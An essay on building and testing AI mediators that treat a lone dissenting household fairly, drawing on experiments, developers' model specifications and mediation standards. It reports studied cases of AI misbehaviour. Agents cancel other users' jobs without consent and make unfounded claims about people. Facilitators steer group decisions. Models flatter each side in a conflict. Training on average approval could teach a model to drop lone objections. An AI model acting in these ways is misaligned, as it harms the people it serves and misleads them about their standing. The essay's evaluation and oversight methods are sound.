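When a clerk records a dissent or a mediator ends a session, someone can question that decision, but software can leave a person out without anyone deciding to.

In 2022, Bakker and colleagues deliberately left some participants' opinions out to test whether their program's group statements reflected the particular people in a group or would have appealed to anybody. In groups of five, the program wrote some statements from only three or four members' opinions, without telling anyone whose it had left out. All five members then rated each statement's quality and their agreement with it on seven-point scales.

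For each statement, the researchers compared the median rating of the people included with that of the people left out. Agreement was 0.47 points higher on average among those included (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). Quality ratings differed by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. The people left out were therefore more likely to disagree with the statement, but both groups thought it was about equally well written.

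This is good evidence that the program used people's opinions, but it also means that you can't tell from the quality of a statement whether someone was left out. The average difference of half a point probably understates how much being ignored would affect a lone dissenter, who has nobody else to make their point. The average includes many people whose views someone else in the group shared, and on about half the questions, all the members had started on the same side.

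Even when the program tries to include everyone, the result may not be a consensus. In 40.8% of rounds on questions that divided a group, it produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. In the rest, each statement had at least one person who didn't agree. Bakker and colleagues warn that someone could present such a statement as unanimous, or use it to justify actions the group never supported.

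An ordinary mediation program could sideline the fifth household in several ways without any instruction to do so.

If the program sorts comments by how many people support them, the fifth household's comment about noise will appear at the bottom of the list, below four comments about cost. A program that chooses among drafts by predicted approval, as the Habermas Machine does, can also hide a draft that the household would have preferred.

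Repeated summarising can remove a participant's objection without any summary containing an obvious lie. Suppose a household writes 300 words about shift work. The first summary might say that one household sleeps during the day and can't accept a machine under its window. A summary of that summary might mention "some concerns about noise", and the final page might say that residents support the project. Seeds for Change points out that a summary carries more weight than an ordinary contribution because it is supposed to represent other people, so those people need a chance to correct it.

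**Muting.** A civility filter may hold back messages it scores as angry. If it relied on one of the emotion models that Dorn and colleagues tested, it could hold back someone's messages because of their dialect.

The program can make these effects visible by showing each household what became of its contribution. For example, it could tell the fifth household, "Your message about daytime sleep appears in the summary as 'concerns about noise'. Is that accurate?" It could also say when it has held back a message and why. *A Short Guide to Consensus Building* recommends that all participants review written summaries and see a draft of the final report before being asked whether they support it. If the fifth household still rejects the text, the program should attach the objection in the household's own words, because a paraphrase could weaken it again.

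### A holdout who wants money

Suppose the fifth household doesn't mind the noise but asks for $10,000 to agree to proposal A. A night worker might ask for the same sum, so the mediator should ask what the payment is for. *A Short Guide to Consensus Building* describes blackmail as outrageous demands that have nothing to do with the issues under discussion. Compensation for lost sleep is related to a noisy machine, but repayment of an old debt is not.

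If a majority can decide, the four can refuse to pay, then record the objection and go ahead. They should still consider the noise complaint on its merits, because a greedy household can also have a real problem with the noise.

If all five must agree, the mediator shouldn't try to get around the veto, however cynical the demand seems. But the four can look for a plan that doesn't need the fifth household's consent, such as smaller machines on their own balconies if the building's rules allow them. With a decent alternative, they would no longer have to pay whatever the fifth asked. The mediator can help them compare the costs, as long as it would be just as willing to help the fifth household examine its own alternatives. It shouldn't call the household a holdout in front of the others, because that would present a guess about its motives as fact.

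### A lone member who is right

Suppose the fifth household notices that the installer measured the noise ten metres from the machine, but its window is three metres away. In the open, the shorter distance would add about 10 decibels, which most people hear as roughly twice as loud. The other four households are tired of the subject and want to vote.

They may be entitled to choose the cheap site, but voting for it doesn't make the installer's figure correct. Before they decide, the mediator should suggest what the Short Guide calls joint fact-finding. The households would agree on what they need to know, who will measure it and how, and what they will do if experts disagree. They might ask an acoustics engineer to estimate the noise level at the window with and without insulation. The four could accept the result and still prefer proposal A, but they would then have to admit they were choosing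 a louder machine.

If the neighbours vote before anyone has checked, the record should include the household's specific prediction, such as "The fifth household expects the noise at its window to be 10 decibels above the installer's figure." The neighbours can test that later, whereas a note that the household objected will be of little use in a year. They could also agree to reopen the decision if the measurement proves the household right. *A Short Guide to Consensus Building* recommends such a clause in any agreement. Quaker experience also supports one. Quakers in Britain describe many occasions when a member deferred to a meeting without giving up their own view, and the wider community later came to accept that view.

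### An abusive member who claims to be silenced

The fifth household might instead send the second repeated insults and threats. When the mediator blocks the messages, the fifth household accuses it of suppressing dissent.

*A Short Guide to Consensus Building* sets out a gradual response. Whoever is running the meeting first reminds the person of the ground rules they signed. If that fails, the people closest to them try to intervene. The next step is to adjourn while the group persuades the person to change their behaviour or leave, and the last resort is to ask the authorities to remove them. This process is too slow for threats, so the mediator should respond to those by stopping contact between the two households at once and bringing in a trained human, especially if the earlier private screening raised any concern about abuse.

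The complaint still deserves an answer, because the program may have blocked legitimate objections along with the insults. A human can read the blocked messages and compare them with what the program let through from the other households. If one of the other four households called the fifth "selfish" every day without a warning, the fifth has a point about unequal treatment, even though its threats remain unacceptable.

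The household can still have a say after it loses access to the chat. It could send its objections in writing to the human, who would remove the abuse and pass on the substance, or it could name someone to speak for it. If the building requires unanimity, the household's consent is still needed, because breaking the rules of a discussion doesn't cancel a right under the building's rules. The mediator may have to end the joint talks and leave the households without an agreement.

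Removal doesn't have to end every relationship either. *Quaker Meeting* (2021) describes a meeting that ended a disruptive man's membership. Several members felt called to keep working with him and had offered to worship with him elsewhere. They accepted the clerk's offer to record them as standing aside, which let the meeting go ahead and let him know they were still available. In the building, a neighbour who gets on with the fifth household could similarly carry its views to the others. The mediator should ask that neighbour privately first, and make it easy to refuse.

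## Writing the rules and training a model to follow them

Whoever runs an AI mediator has to decide most of this in advance, from how it records dissent to when it blocks an abusive message. The answers depend on whom the mediator works for.

### Whom the mediator serves

Suppose the company that manages the building pays for the program, and it wants a heat pump installed before winter but doesn't much care where. A mediator that serves the company will hurry everyone along, and one that serves the majority will favor the cheap site. A mediator that serves each participant has the same duties to the fifth household as to the other four, without being anyone's advocate.

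Only an instruction to serve each participant fits AFCC's definition of impartiality, which includes a commitment to assist all participants "as opposed to any one individual". An instruction to serve "the group" is risky because a program may take the group to mean most of its members.

The company can still make ordinary choices, such as how much to spend on the program, but it shouldn't pay per settlement, because AFCC bars fees that depend on the result. A mediator with a conflict of interest must disclose it and may continue only if every party signs a waiver. If the conflict has made the mediator partial, the mediator must withdraw even if everyone has signed. So if the other four households bought the subscription, the program should tell the fifth at the start and ask whether it is willing to continue.

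### One shared agent or one for each household

The households could avoid divided loyalty by each having their own AI agent negotiate for them. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared this arrangement with a single shared agent. They built 77 scenarios in which several users' requests competed for something they shared, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group order. On average, separate agents produced worse results for the group in all four types of scenario, even when they could message each other.

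The group orders and bookings are the closest to the heat pump dispute. In each, one user made a request that affected the others, such as paying more than an even share so that the rest could pay less. The shared agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams of separate agents. In the teams, the request reached the agent that placed the order in 94–99% of completed cases, but when that agent placed the order, it had the message in its context, the text a model works from, in only 47–67% of cases. Teams honoured the request 56–68% of the time if the agent had the message in context and 19–36% if it didn't.

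The fifth household could therefore have a loyal advocate and still lose because another agent acted before reading its message. Separate agents also made unfounded claims about people. Claude Opus 5 judged that this happened in more than half of the Claude teams' runs, but it was one of the two models in those teams, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against people's. In a mediation, a false claim that the fifth household is fine with a proposal could do a lot of damage.

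No real users took part, and the scenarios allowed useful compromises, so the results may not carry over to a bitter dispute. When four or eight users shared a computing budget, Claude teams beat the shared agent once the researchers added a lead agent that had no user of its own and ranked jobs by value. The households could use a similar mix, keeping their own AI advisers and having one mediator coordinate them. But the mediator would need a different instruction from the lead agent's, because maximising total value would mean choosing proposal A on the scores the households gave earlier.

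Some households may bring a chatbot anyway. When only one party has a lawyer present, AFCC tells the mediator to consider the imbalance and allows a pause or extra support for the other side. The same approach would be sensible when only one household has a good AI adviser.

### What developers ask of their models

Most operators build on a model whose developer has already decided which instructions take priority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranked OpenAI's fixed rules first, followed by its adjustable system rules, instructions from the business building the product, instructions from users, and finally guidelines, which context alone could override. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) found in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the ranking was fundamentally unchanged.

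In the 2025 version, OpenAI justified giving businesses broad latitude partly by trusting that those with overly restrictive rules would lose customers. Competition protects a dissenter much less, because the fifth household can't use a different mediator without leaving the talks, and its neighbours may like the restriction it objects to.

The 2025 version also had a model follow the later of two conflicting instructions from the same level. This makes sense for one person who changes their mind, but in a chat with five households who all count as users, it could let whoever types last decide. If the fifth household asks to keep the roof on the list and a neighbour then asks to drop it, the mediator shouldn't obey either. Its operator needs to write a separate rule, for example that a proposal stays on the list until the household that made it withdraws it.

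*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to authority. Anthropic generally gets the most trust, followed by operators (the businesses using its models) and then users, although users have some entitlements that operators can't override. The legal scholar Yuval Shany credits Anthropic with disclosing that its own interests generally take precedence (University of Oxford, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*).

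The constitution asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation, but not to represent their interests. This rule suits an agent negotiating for one household, but not a mediator. The operator should therefore make clear that all five households are users with equal standing, whichever one opened the account.

Claude should also respect users' right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". But the fifth household has that right over its sleep, and the other households have it over their budgets, so respect for autonomy can't settle where the machine goes.

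Hidden instructions are a bigger danger. Askell and colleagues want Claude to follow an unexplained instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. Their example is an airline that tells its customer service chatbot not to discuss the weather. "Do not discuss the roof" might pass the same test, since a surveyor could have ruled the roof out. The fifth household wouldn't see the instruction, so the operator should publish everything it tells the mediator to do.

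Under the constitution, Claude should be even-handed by default on political topics and should not volunteer its opinions. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's 2026 rules let its model take a side when someone asks, but that it should otherwise approach questions objectively. A mediator needs a stricter rule, because it would otherwise give a verdict as soon as a household asked who was right.

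OpenAI's new text on paternalism is more useful to a mediator. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model undermines someone's agency when it privately decides what they "really" want. The model may raise things the person has overlooked, but shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually choose as a choice they have made. Many drafting systems depend on such predictions. A mediator could reasonably use a predicted score to decide which draft to show the fifth household first, but it shouldn't count a high score as the household's agreement.

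Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as these documents intend, so an operator can't rely on the documents alone.

### Turning duties into rules

Anthropic generally prefers to develop a model's judgement rather than give it strict rules. But Askell and colleagues think strict rules make sense when mistakes would be severe, when the model's judgement may not be robust enough, or when people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. Disputes often meet the last condition, because every household has something to gain by persuading the mediator to take its side.

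AFCC uses "shall" for compulsory duties and "should" for those with rare exceptions, as the older *Model Standards* do, and "may" for practices that mediators can take or leave. An operator can borrow all three:

- **May:** An AI mediator may suggest a break or a visit to hear the machine.
- **Should:** An AI mediator should put the same question to all five households, and should let each of them correct a summary of its views.
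- **Shall:** An AI mediator shall say that it is an AI and who is paying for it, and shall never count silence as consent.

A mandatory rule needs careful wording because the program can't make exceptions to it. "The mediator shall keep private messages confidential" would stop the program from reporting a threat of violence. AFCC allows disclosures that the law permits or requires, and has the mediator explain these exceptions beforehand.

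Specific rules also tend to work better than general ones. In Paliskara and colleagues' clinic scenarios, agents often sent urgent patients elsewhere or booked them too late. When the researchers gave the agents concrete instructions, such as to offer no alternative to a same-day visit and to book before ending the call, the success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for one Claude model and from 65.3% to 91.8% for another. For a mediator, "respect minority views" is probably too vague. A better rule is "Before any vote, ask each objector what change would make the proposal acceptable, and show the answer to everyone", because the program can act on it and the households can check whether it did.

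But written rules may not be enough. In the group orders, telling agents not to override each other or check out early helped the Claude teams, but overrides continued. The researchers also reran cases in which the team had failed to honour the request, this time blocking checkout until the agent had read every waiting message. The two Claude models succeeded in 73% and 62% of these reruns, compared with 46% and 30% of reruns with no changes.

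An operator should build its mandatory rules into the software where it can. For example, the program could block publication of a final text until every household has opened it and answered. It could also record its reason whenever it departs from a "should" rule. Software can't enforce a ban on pressuring people as easily, because recognising pressure takes judgement.

### Five questions before going ahead

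These duties still leave the mediator to work out what to do about a particular objection. It can ask five questions in order:

| Question | What the program can do | Where it needs a human |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is anyone unsafe or under pressure? | Ask everyone privately and stop contact after a threat | Always, to follow up a worrying answer |
| 2. What causes the objection? | Ask, suggest an explanation and let the person correct it | If the person wants one, or the program can't tell |
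| 3. Is this person's consent needed? | Find the relevant rule and quote it | If the rule is unclear or someone disputes it |
| 4. What would accommodation cost, and whom? | Compare prices and ask what each option would mean for people | To measure noise or check a contested figure |
| 5. Who may decide to go ahead? | Name who has the authority and record the decision | Always, because the program can't decide |

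The mediator asks about safety first because a frightened person may answer later questions falsely. It should also ask about cost even when the objector's consent isn't needed, because otherwise an outvoted household would never find out whether its problem had a cheap solution.

Suppose the AI mediator begins by asking each household privately whether anything makes it hard to say no. The second household writes that the fourth looks after its children and that it would rather not be seen to disagree. With permission, the AI passes this on to a human mediator, who phones the second household. The household says it isn't afraid of anyone, but would vote differently in a secret ballot. The human mediator tells the AI to hold a secret ballot.

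The fifth household explains that someone there works nights. The program replies that quiet between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. seems to matter more to them than the site. The household confirms this, so nobody needs to diagnose its motives further.

The building's rules require a majority for repairs and the agreement of all five households for new installations. The heat pump will replace an old boiler, so it could count as either. The program quotes both clauses and suggests that the households ask a lawyer, because it shouldn't choose the interpretation that gets the project moving. The lawyer advises that a majority is enough.

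The program then lists the cost of insulation, the extra $2,000 per household for the roof, and the possibility of switching the machine off for six hours a day. It lacks the information to determine whether the building would stay warm, so the installer has to answer that question. If it would, switching the machine off may cost very little.

Finally, the households vote in secret. They might all accept the switch-off. If they reject it and choose proposal A by three votes to two, the program records the result and the objections. If the lawyer had advised that all five households must agree, the same vote would have produced no decision, and the program would have had to report that.

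### Guidance on AI and the right to a human review

Professional guidance also requires human involvement, though usually in more general terms. In spring 2026, the National Center for Technology and Dispute Resolution and the International Council for Online Dispute Resolution published guidance for judges, lawyers, mediators and arbitrators who use AI, extending standards they first issued in 2022. According to UMass Amherst's *UMass-Based Center Issues New Guidance on AI Use in Dispute Resolution*, the guidance calls for consistent human oversight and clear disclosure of when practitioners use AI. It also includes a checklist for assessing a tool before using it, covering access, fairness, legal compliance and data protection.

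Practitioners remain responsible for decisions they make with AI's help. This rule is easy to apply when a mediator uses software to prepare for a session. If a program runs the session alone, no practitioner is there to take responsibility, so before the talks begin, the operator should name someone who will.

The American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) publish the *AAAi Standards* on AI and encourage others in the field to apply them. Under these standards, organisations that administer disputes should design AI systems with human oversight that will "preserve control over critical decisions". Mediators and arbitrators should tell participants how AI informs their work and avoid relying too heavily on output from a single party or vendor. The standards don't define a critical decision. For an AI mediator, the term should at least cover removing a participant,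 ending the talks and declaring that an agreement exists.

A dissenter also needs a way to bring in a human when the program hasn't asked for one. The fifth household might complain that the program misreported its objection, blocked a message or left out the roof. A human reviewer could restore the message, correct the summary or have the program repeat a step, but couldn't order the machine moved, because a human mediator couldn't do that either.

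Such an appeal would do little good if the installer had already drilled the wall, so the households should agree to hold off on the disputed step until the reviewer replies. They should also set a deadline, perhaps a week, so that no one can use appeals to delay the project indefinitely. The reviewer's pay shouldn't depend on whether the heat pump goes ahead.

AAA-ICDR warns mediators and arbitrators not to let automated summaries overshadow the evidence. With the household's permission, the reviewer should therefore read its original messages before reading the program's summary of them.

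### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including record-keeping and human oversight. These systems include AI that helps a court research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. They also include AI used in a similar way in arbitration, mediation and other ways of resolving disputes out of court. An explanatory passage, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 61*, limits the out-of-court uses to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties.

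It is unclear how many AI mediators the high-risk category includes. The dispute examples in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* all concern courts. A program that only transcribes a hearing isn't high-risk, but that could change if AI then selects the key arguments or makes recommendations to the judge. By analogy, a mediator that carries messages and counts votes probably isn't high-risk. One that tells the fifth household how a court would rule is much closer to the category, particularly if the households later sign a binding settlement.

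The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For uses such as dispute resolution, they now apply from 2 December 2027. A separate duty in the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires AI systems to be designed so that people know they are dealing with one, unless that is obvious.

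### Training a model on people's approval

A model may not follow even a well-written rule if its training rewarded something else. In 2022, for example, Bakker and colleagues had people rate drafts of group statements, then trained a language model further on the drafts that people considered well written. This taught the model to write clearly but couldn't teach it to include everyone, because people whose opinions it had left out still considered its statements well written.

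The researchers also trained an approval model, which needs to learn what each person would agree with. A common method uses pairs of drafts that the same person has rated. The model gives each draft a score *r* for that person, and the scores imply a probability that the person prefers draft X to draft Y:

P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_X − *r*_Y))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as likely as possible.

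The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding two points to all of the fifth household's scores would change neither the predictions of what it prefers nor which proposal has the highest mean. But it could change the winner under a rule that ranks proposals by their lowest score. With the households' earlier scores, the winner would switch from the roof to the insulation. A rule meant to protect the least satisfied household would then depend on an arbitrary number. The operator can reduce this problem by also having people compare every draft with "no agreement" and setting that option's score to zero for everyone.

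During training, an operator can vary the welfare formula's inequality aversion, which is the extra weight it gives to low scores. If each training example includes the setting, one model can learn to write drafts for several settings, and the households could compare them. The benefit may be small for written statements, since Bakker and colleagues found no reliable advantage from changing the formula.

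Leaving out opinions at random may be more useful. For some of the training drafts, the program would ignore one participant's opinion, and that person would rate the draft. The approval model would learn how strongly people react to being ignored, which it could hardly learn from drafts that mention everybody. The choice of whom to ignore has to be random, because always leaving out the minority would teach the model to associate unusual opinions with omission. The participants should know that their opinions may be left out, and an operator should never do this in a real dispute.

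### Why average approval is a poor target

Suppose one draft for the building mentions the night worker's sleep, and a second drops this and has a smoother paragraph about savings. Four households like the second draft 0.3 points more, and the fifth likes it 1.1 points less. The four gain 1.2 points between them, so total approval rises by 0.1 and the average by 0.02. A model that learns to maximise average approval should therefore learn to drop the sentence about sleep.

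Even a gain of 0.02 can matter, because some common training methods compare several drafts with one another and rescale the differences. A draft that scores slightly higher than the others can then get as much credit as one that scores much higher. Over thousands of examples, the model could learn to leave out lone objections as a matter of style.

Scoring by the geometric mean would have flagged this case. If the four started at 6 and the fifth at 3, the ordinary mean would rise from 5.40 to 5.42, but the geometric mean would fall from 5.22 to 4.96. An operator could also refuse to reward any draft that lowers someone's approval by more than, say, half a point. That might make the model overly cautious, because an accurate sentence about the roof's cost could lower the fifth household's approval as much as an unfair one.

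Rewarding accuracy separately may be better. Each participant in the training data could rate how faithfully a draft states their own view, and the draft's accuracy score would be the lowest of these ratings. The fifth household might hate a statement that recommends proposal A but still agree that it describes their objection correctly.

Rewarding group results can encourage worse behaviour than omission. In Paliskara and colleagues' computing scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, though one of the Claude models never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The researchers weren't training the agents, but training them only on the group's score would probably encourage more interference.

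Training can improve skills such as timing an intervention, in *CC-Mediation*, or inferring people's priorities, in Cui and Lin's experiment. Neither project trained a model to treat a dissenter fairly, which may be harder to teach with a few simple rules because narrow training can have broad effects. Askell and colleagues worry that a model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. Similarly, a mediator trained to always add "some residents disagree" could learn that mentioning a dissenter is enough.

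### Flattering both sides

An AI mediator that flatters each participant can make a quarrel worse. *ELEPHANT* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presented models with moral conflicts from each person's side in turn. In 48% of cases, the models told both people that they weren't in the wrong. If a mediator did this in private sessions, the fifth household would end up believing that its neighbours were selfish, and the neighbours would believe that the fifth household was being difficult.

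In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues had people talk to an AI about a real conflict in their lives. Those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. An operator that trains its mediator on users' ratings could therefore produce one that people like but that makes their conflicts harder to resolve.

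Constantin reports that OpenAI's 2026 rules forbid its model from telling people what it thinks they want to hear. Bergen and Kraus more than halved their program's affirming messages with instructions alone. Training could go further by giving the model the same dispute from each side and rewarding it for consistency between the two conversations. The model would have to report the same noise figures to both sides and admit the same weaknesses in each side's case, but it wouldn't have to decide who was right. Human raters could also read each private reply as if they were the other household and mark anything they would consider unfair.

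The mediator can still be kind. "It must be hard to sleep during the day" acknowledges the fifth household's problem, whereas "Your neighbours should have thought of that" takes its side. The training examples should include many pairs like this, because a model that learns only to affirm less may become cold.

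## Checking whether a mediator is even-handed

After training a mediator, an operator has to check how it treats dissenters. Participants' satisfaction is a poor test of this. People give flattering models higher ratings, and the juniors in Lee and colleagues' experiment were happier with decisions that still usually went the seniors' way.

### Satisfied groups and shifted money

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had 879 participants divide $7,200 of real donations among nine charities. Each group of three held three five-minute text discussions, each about a different set of three charities. Every member privately chose a split before and after each discussion. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the final payout.

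In the first study, 68 groups tried Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators, all with the same short prompt. In the second, 225 groups held one discussion without a facilitator and tried two versions of Gemini. One version summarised what people had said, and the other looked for particular problems, such as one person dominating or the group agreeing without giving reasons, and responded to them.

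The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the average squared difference between two members' amounts for the same charity, and *D*ₑ is the average squared difference between any two of the group's nine amounts. If all three members choose the same unequal split, alpha is 1. If each member gives everything to a different charity, alpha is −1/3. The researchers rescaled alpha so that these two cases score 100 and 0.

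One weakness of the measure is that three members who choose 34/33/33, 33/34/33 and 33/33/34 also score 0, although they almost agree. The researchers therefore calculated other measures, such as how far the members' splits moved towards each other. In the second study, these also differed little between conditions.

Facilitation didn't significantly improve agreement. In the second study, the score rose by 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summarising version and 26.4 with the problem-spotting one. There was little room for improvement, because at least half of the discussions without a facilitator ended in perfect agreement.

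But the facilitators seem to have changed where the money went. The Global Fund for Women's average share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the problem-spotting version than without a facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising version. This is steering, which means that the mediator shifts a group's decision in a way the group didn't choose. Judging by the transcripts, it seems to have happened because the facilitators kept restating splits that people had proposed, which could make an unusual proposal look like a serious option. An AI mediator could do the same for proposal A by mentioning the site under the window in every summary.

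Parisi and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. Each group discussed each charity only once, so they were comparing different groups, whose members may have started with different preferences. Testing nine charities under two strategies also gave them 18 chances to find a difference, although this one (p < 0.001) would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

Participants significantly preferred having a facilitator, and many wrote that it made sure everyone was heard. But participation was no more equal with one. The variance in how many messages each member sent was 2.2 without a facilitator, 2.4 with the summarising version and 2.1 with the problem-spotting one. Ratings of "I felt heard and understood during the discussion" were no higher either, averaging 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either version.

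Five minutes is short, and these participants had no real conflict of interest. In a longer dispute, repetition might steer people more, or they might have time to notice it. The study also had no human facilitator for comparison. Still, an operator that looked only at agreement and satisfaction would have missed the change in the payout, so operators also need to test what the mediator does.

### Swapping the households

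An operator can test for favouritism by changing who makes an objection while keeping everything else the same. Suppose the operator saves the five households' opening messages and has the program write 50 drafts from them, since a language model may write something different each time. The operator then swaps the third and fifth households' messages, so that the fifth household's objection now comes from the third, and has the program write another 50 drafts.

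The operator also moves the machine under the third household's window, because the facts have to change along with the complainant. If the third household complained about its sleep while the machine was still under the fifth's window, its objection would be weaker and the draft should change.

Now only the names differ. If 40 of the first 50 drafts mention the roof and only 25 of the second 50 do, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The program may be reacting to a surname, to the order of the messages or to a note about who pays for the subscription. The operator can find the cause by changing one of these at a time. The operator can also keep the names and rewrite the objection in another dialect or in weaker English.

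To check whether the program favours the majority, the operator can swap the sides, so that four households want the roof and one wants the cheap site. Swapping only the names can't show this, because the objector is still outnumbered. If the program recommends the cheap site before and after the sides are swapped, it favours that site. If it sides with the four households each time, it favours the majority, which is hard to defend if all five households must agree.

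Swap tests are easy to run because they need only saved or invented messages. But the operator has to test the exact program the households will use, including its hidden instructions. The tests also miss whatever happens once people reply, such as a household giving up after being asked a third sceptical question.

### Removing one household's message

Bakker and colleagues left out people's opinions to test whether their program was using them. An operator can run a similar test on a copy of a finished dispute, so that no one in a live dispute is ignored. The operator removes the fifth household's message, has the program write new drafts, and compares them with drafts based on all five messages.

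Drafts will differ even when the messages are identical, so the operator needs to measure that variation first. If removing the fifth household's message changes the drafts no more than that, the program probably didn't use it. However, if the second household made the same objection, removing only the fifth's message might change nothing even though the program used both.

A large change doesn't necessarily mean the program treated the fifth household well either, because it may have mentioned the objection only to dismiss it. The household could read both drafts, without knowing which one used its message, and say which treats it better.

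### Comparing outcomes with and without the mediator

The most direct test for steering compares decisions made with and without the mediator. The mediator has to be assigned at random, because groups that choose one may be friendlier to begin with. A service with a waiting list could offer the mediator to some groups at random and compare their decisions with those of groups that settle their disputes while they wait.

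*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* compared an AI mediator, a novice human mediator and no mediator in 164 role-played disputes over an online purchase. Talks failed in 47% of disputes with the AI, 58% with the human and 54% with no mediator, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The researchers also scored the result for each side separately, based on that side's own priorities. An operator should do the same, because a mediator that takes 20 points from one party and gives 25 to another raises the combined score while leaving the first party worse off.

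The AI suggested a trade-off 38% of the times it could speak, compared with 7% for the humans. That may help people find better deals, but it also gives the AI many more chances to steer them. The experiment can't show whether the AI favoured buyers or sellers, because a language model always played the buyer, with the same priorities each time.

A comparison like this shows that outcomes changed, but not whether the change was unfair. If lone objectors do better with a mediator, the mediator may be biased towards them, or it may have got the others to listen to them.

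### Whose views the model gets wrong

Tessler and colleagues argue that an approval model, which predicts people's reactions to drafts, should be equally accurate for everyone. It may predict reactions less accurately for people who come from under-represented groups, struggle to express themselves or write in non-standard English.

To check this, the operator needs real ratings to compare with the predictions, including ratings of drafts that the program rejected. It should then calculate the average error for each type of participant and note whether the predictions were too high or too low. If the model overestimates the fifth household's approval of the insulation by one point and underestimates the other four households' approval by a quarter of a point each, the average error for the group is zero even though every prediction is wrong.

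*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) applied a similar test to summaries. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI is changing people's lives, and asked the writers whether most Americans would disagree with them. Language models summarised the opinions, and a separate judge model scored how well each summary represented each person, from 0 to 1. Scores for people who thought they were in a minority were up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI.

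The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content. These scored 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI, compared with a gap of at most 0.002 when the researchers divided people at random. The gaps are small, but the two methods identified almost entirely different people, so an operator that checks only one kind of minority will miss most of the other. People who felt alone often wrote much the same as everyone else, and people with unusual arguments often didn't know their arguments were unusual.

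### Asking dissenters and reading the logs

When an operator surveys participants, it should report dissenters' answers separately, because an average rating can hide one unhappy household. Before the discussion starts, it has to record who disagrees, because a household that gives in may later describe itself as part of the majority.

Specific questions are more useful than a rating. The operator should ask the dissenting household whether the summary stated its objection correctly, whether it could have refused, and whether the mediator told it anything that turned out to be false. The operator should also ask the other households the same questions, and ask everyone again after the machine has run for a winter. It needs to combine answers from many buildings, because a result for "dissenters" in a building with only one would identify that household. The survey will still miss people who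 walked out and don't reply.

A reviewer needs the logs of the private sessions to tell whether the mediator questioned everyone alike. The reviewer could count how many sceptical questions each household received, how often the mediator recommended a proposal, and how often it repeated a request after a refusal. Unequal counts aren't proof of bias, since the mediator may need to ask a night worker more questions about their schedule than it asks a neighbour who simply agrees. The reviewer therefore also has to read the exchanges.

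An operator can make a mediator easier to check by having it record why it spoke. Parisi and colleagues' problem-spotting facilitator did this, recording uneven participation 277 times and choosing to invite quieter members to speak in 251 of those cases. But a model also writes these records, and the reason it gives may not be what caused its behaviour. Logs also leave out conversations held away from the program and, unless the operator saves them, drafts that nobody saw.

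### What the benchmarks score

Developers can also test a mediator on a benchmark, a standard set of cases with a fixed scoring method. In most of the recent benchmarks for mediators, language models play the parties, so researchers can run the same dispute with and without a mediator.

*ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used six negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School. When the simulated parties were competitive, agreement rose by 10.7 percentage points with the better of two mediators and by 6.8 points without a mediator. When the parties tended to avoid conflict, agreement rose less with either mediator than without one.

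The quality of an intervention was also almost uncorrelated with whether agreement then improved. Agreement often fell after a good intervention, partly because the mediator had revealed a hidden disagreement. A mediator scored on immediate agreement could therefore lose points for helping the second household admit that it hates proposal A.

In *ProMediConv*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) reconstructed conversations from 972 published Chinese mediation cases. They found that AI mediators sometimes reached superficial agreements without dealing with everyone's claims. This made the mediators look efficient, so the researchers also tracked each party through four stages of behaviour and averaged the changes. Their measure can expose some of these agreements, but the average can hide one party's setback. If four of five households moved forward one stage and the fifth moved back one, the score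 would still be positive, at 0.6.

Most of these benchmarks use a language model as the judge, so their scores are only as good as its judgement:

| Benchmark | What it scores | How well the scoring matched people's |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Change in agreement, speed of response, quality of interventions | 91% match on which of two excerpts showed more agreement |
| Yun and colleagues | Share of the remaining disagreement that the mediator closes, timing and effect of interventions | Correlation of 0.82 with two experts |
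| Wei and colleagues | Whether and how fast the dispute ends, change in each party's behaviour | Correlation of 0.74 between the behaviour measure and eight experienced mediators' judgements of success |
| *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* | How well a summary represents each person, and its detail, neutrality and usefulness for policy | Correlations below 0.4 for general models, about 0.48 for a specially trained judge |

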